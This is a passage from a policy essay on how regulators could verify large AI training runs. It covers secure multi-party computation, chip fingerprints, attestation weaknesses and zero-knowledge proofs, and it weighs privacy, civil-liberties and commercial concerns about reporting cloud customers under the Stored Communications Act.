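| Sum | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |

Each provider adds up the parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums come to 12, or 1.2×10^26 operations, and no provider has shown the others its own figure. A further calculation of the same kind can reveal only whether the total is above 10, without revealing the 12. (Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that the parts give nothing away.)

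This technique, called secure multi-party computation, is mature enough for the job. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to set prices for sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids, and employers in Boston have used it to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls. Adding up a few invoices is a smaller calculation. It is harder to agree on who counts as the same customer and to make sure that providers enter their numbers honestly. Privacy law would also still apply, because the fact that a named customer passed the threshold is information about that customer. The providers could share it with one another but would need consent, legal process or a new exception to give it to BIS.

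Checks inside the hardware could cover developers that own their chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and that the developer keep a log of its training. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they matched the log, rerunning small parts of the training where necessary. They could do this in a secure facility without taking away the weights.

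The sample can be small. If a secret run uses 25,000 chips out of a million, or 2.5%, the chance that 120 randomly chosen chips all miss it is:

(1 − 0.025)^120 = about 0.05

Inspectors would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved, provided the developer had not hidden any chips from the count or tampered with their records. Nobody appears to have tried the full scheme on a large commercial cluster. Rerunning training also requires inspectors to reproduce results that vary slightly between machines.

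Confidential computing already uses a software check that could also confirm that a machine is running an approved meter, which would report only whether a job has passed a limit. But in October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign these checks. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is difficult for a customer to get in someone else's data centre but easy for a developer to get in its own. The meter would therefore be least trustworthy in developers' own data centres, where a government most needs it.

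A zero-knowledge proof would depend much less on trusted hardware. It lets a developer prove a statement about its training, such as which data it used, without revealing the data or the model. In 2024, a research system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger and takes a great many steps to train. Provers are getting faster, but they are still far too slow to prove an entire frontier training run. Even if a developer could prove one run, that would not show that it had done no others.

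In 2026, signed invoices and secure addition would give a government most of what it needs for a rule about size. The more ambitious methods matter for rules about data or safety tests, and for agreements between countries that do not trust each other's companies.

### Would the data stay with the agency?

Civil liberties groups have long warned that governments find new uses for information once they have it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the 2015 cybersecurity act partly because police could use what companies shared to investigate unrelated crimes. Tax inspectors, immigration officials or an administration in a dispute with one of the developers might similarly want to use a list of large AI customers.

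The FBI's use of foreign intelligence data supports the worry. Under section 702, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and the FBI may search that data for information about Americans. It ran up to 3.4 million such searches in the year to November 2021. The published figure for 2023 was about 57,000, after the bureau had tightened its rules and changed how it counted searches. Internal rules can make a difference, but the FBI tightened them only after courts and Congress had learned of widespread mistakes.

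The best protection is to collect little data. A file of 40 company names and their chip-hours is of limited use to an immigration officer, but adding the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the companies' staff would make it obviously tempting. A file without those details would also do less damage if someone stole it. Hackers who compromised software from SolarWinds in 2020 got into the Commerce Department, the agency that would receive the reports.

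Small customers also object to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which would have ended anonymous hosting for a dissident's website or a journalist's file server. BIS set no minimum size for the checks because it was also looking for hackers. Nobody can anonymously rent 25,000 chips for four months, so even a threshold as low as a million dollars of compute would leave anonymous hosting as it is. The danger is that Congress would cover AI training and hacking in one law, as BIS did in one draft regulation, and apply the lower threshold meant for catching hackers to both.

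A scheme aimed at foreign adversaries also encourages suspicion of people because of their nationality. Under the Cloud Security Act, the provider would decide what looked like misuse, and a Chinese student in Boston might never learn that the provider had reported them. Limiting reports to rentals above a minimum size and giving the customer a copy would remove much of this problem, but these changes would make the bill less useful to a provider that suspects a small customer of spying.

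### Would customers leave?

Cloud companies worry that foreign customers will not rent from a provider that reports them to the US government. They had the same fear in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from technology companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that year that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. Some customers may well have left, but the industry grew enormously. Amazon's cloud revenue, for example, rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $108 billion in 2024.

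That history is only partly reassuring, because the companies might have grown even faster without the revelations, and European governments have since become much keener on local providers. But a developer training a large model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, and few companies outside the United States can supply them without American export licences. Washington could make comparable checks a condition of those licences, as it has begun to do, so that customers would gain less by leaving an American provider.

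Developers fear that a report will reveal their plans to a rival. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts cyber threat indicators shared with the government from freedom of information requests, and a compute law could exempt developers' reports in the same way. Delaying the reports would also help. An agency that wants to know who can train the largest models loses little if it receives the figures three months late, but one that wants to stop a training run before it finishes would need them sooner.

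### Reforms that would tighten the SCA

Most proposals to update ECPA would give customers more protection. For example, Pell and Salgado want a definition of "processing services", which could make clear that the SCA covers rented chips. Congress could also drop the requirement that a provider serve the public, which would protect a developer that is its provider's only customer.

The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying customer records from data brokers that the original provider could not have handed over. A private clearing house for training reports could not then have sold its data to those agencies, but it might still have been able to give the data away, because the ban covered only exchanges for something of value.

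Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would stop foreign governments from using the CLOUD Act to make American providers adopt a particular design or weaken a product's security (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *The Global Trust in American Online Services Act*, 2025). These governments could initially impose secrecy for only 180 days, though their courts could extend it. The proposal would protect confidential computing from a British order, for example, but it would not affect what a provider may tell BIS.

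These reforms are compatible with a narrow exception for training reports. Privacy advocates mostly want to protect the contents of people's files and messages, which a regulator doesn't need in order to count chip-hours. Congress could therefore strengthen protection for contents and permit reports on very large rentals in the same bill. If it only tightened the SCA, regulators would have to rely on developers' own reports, customers' consent and the conditions attached to chip exports.
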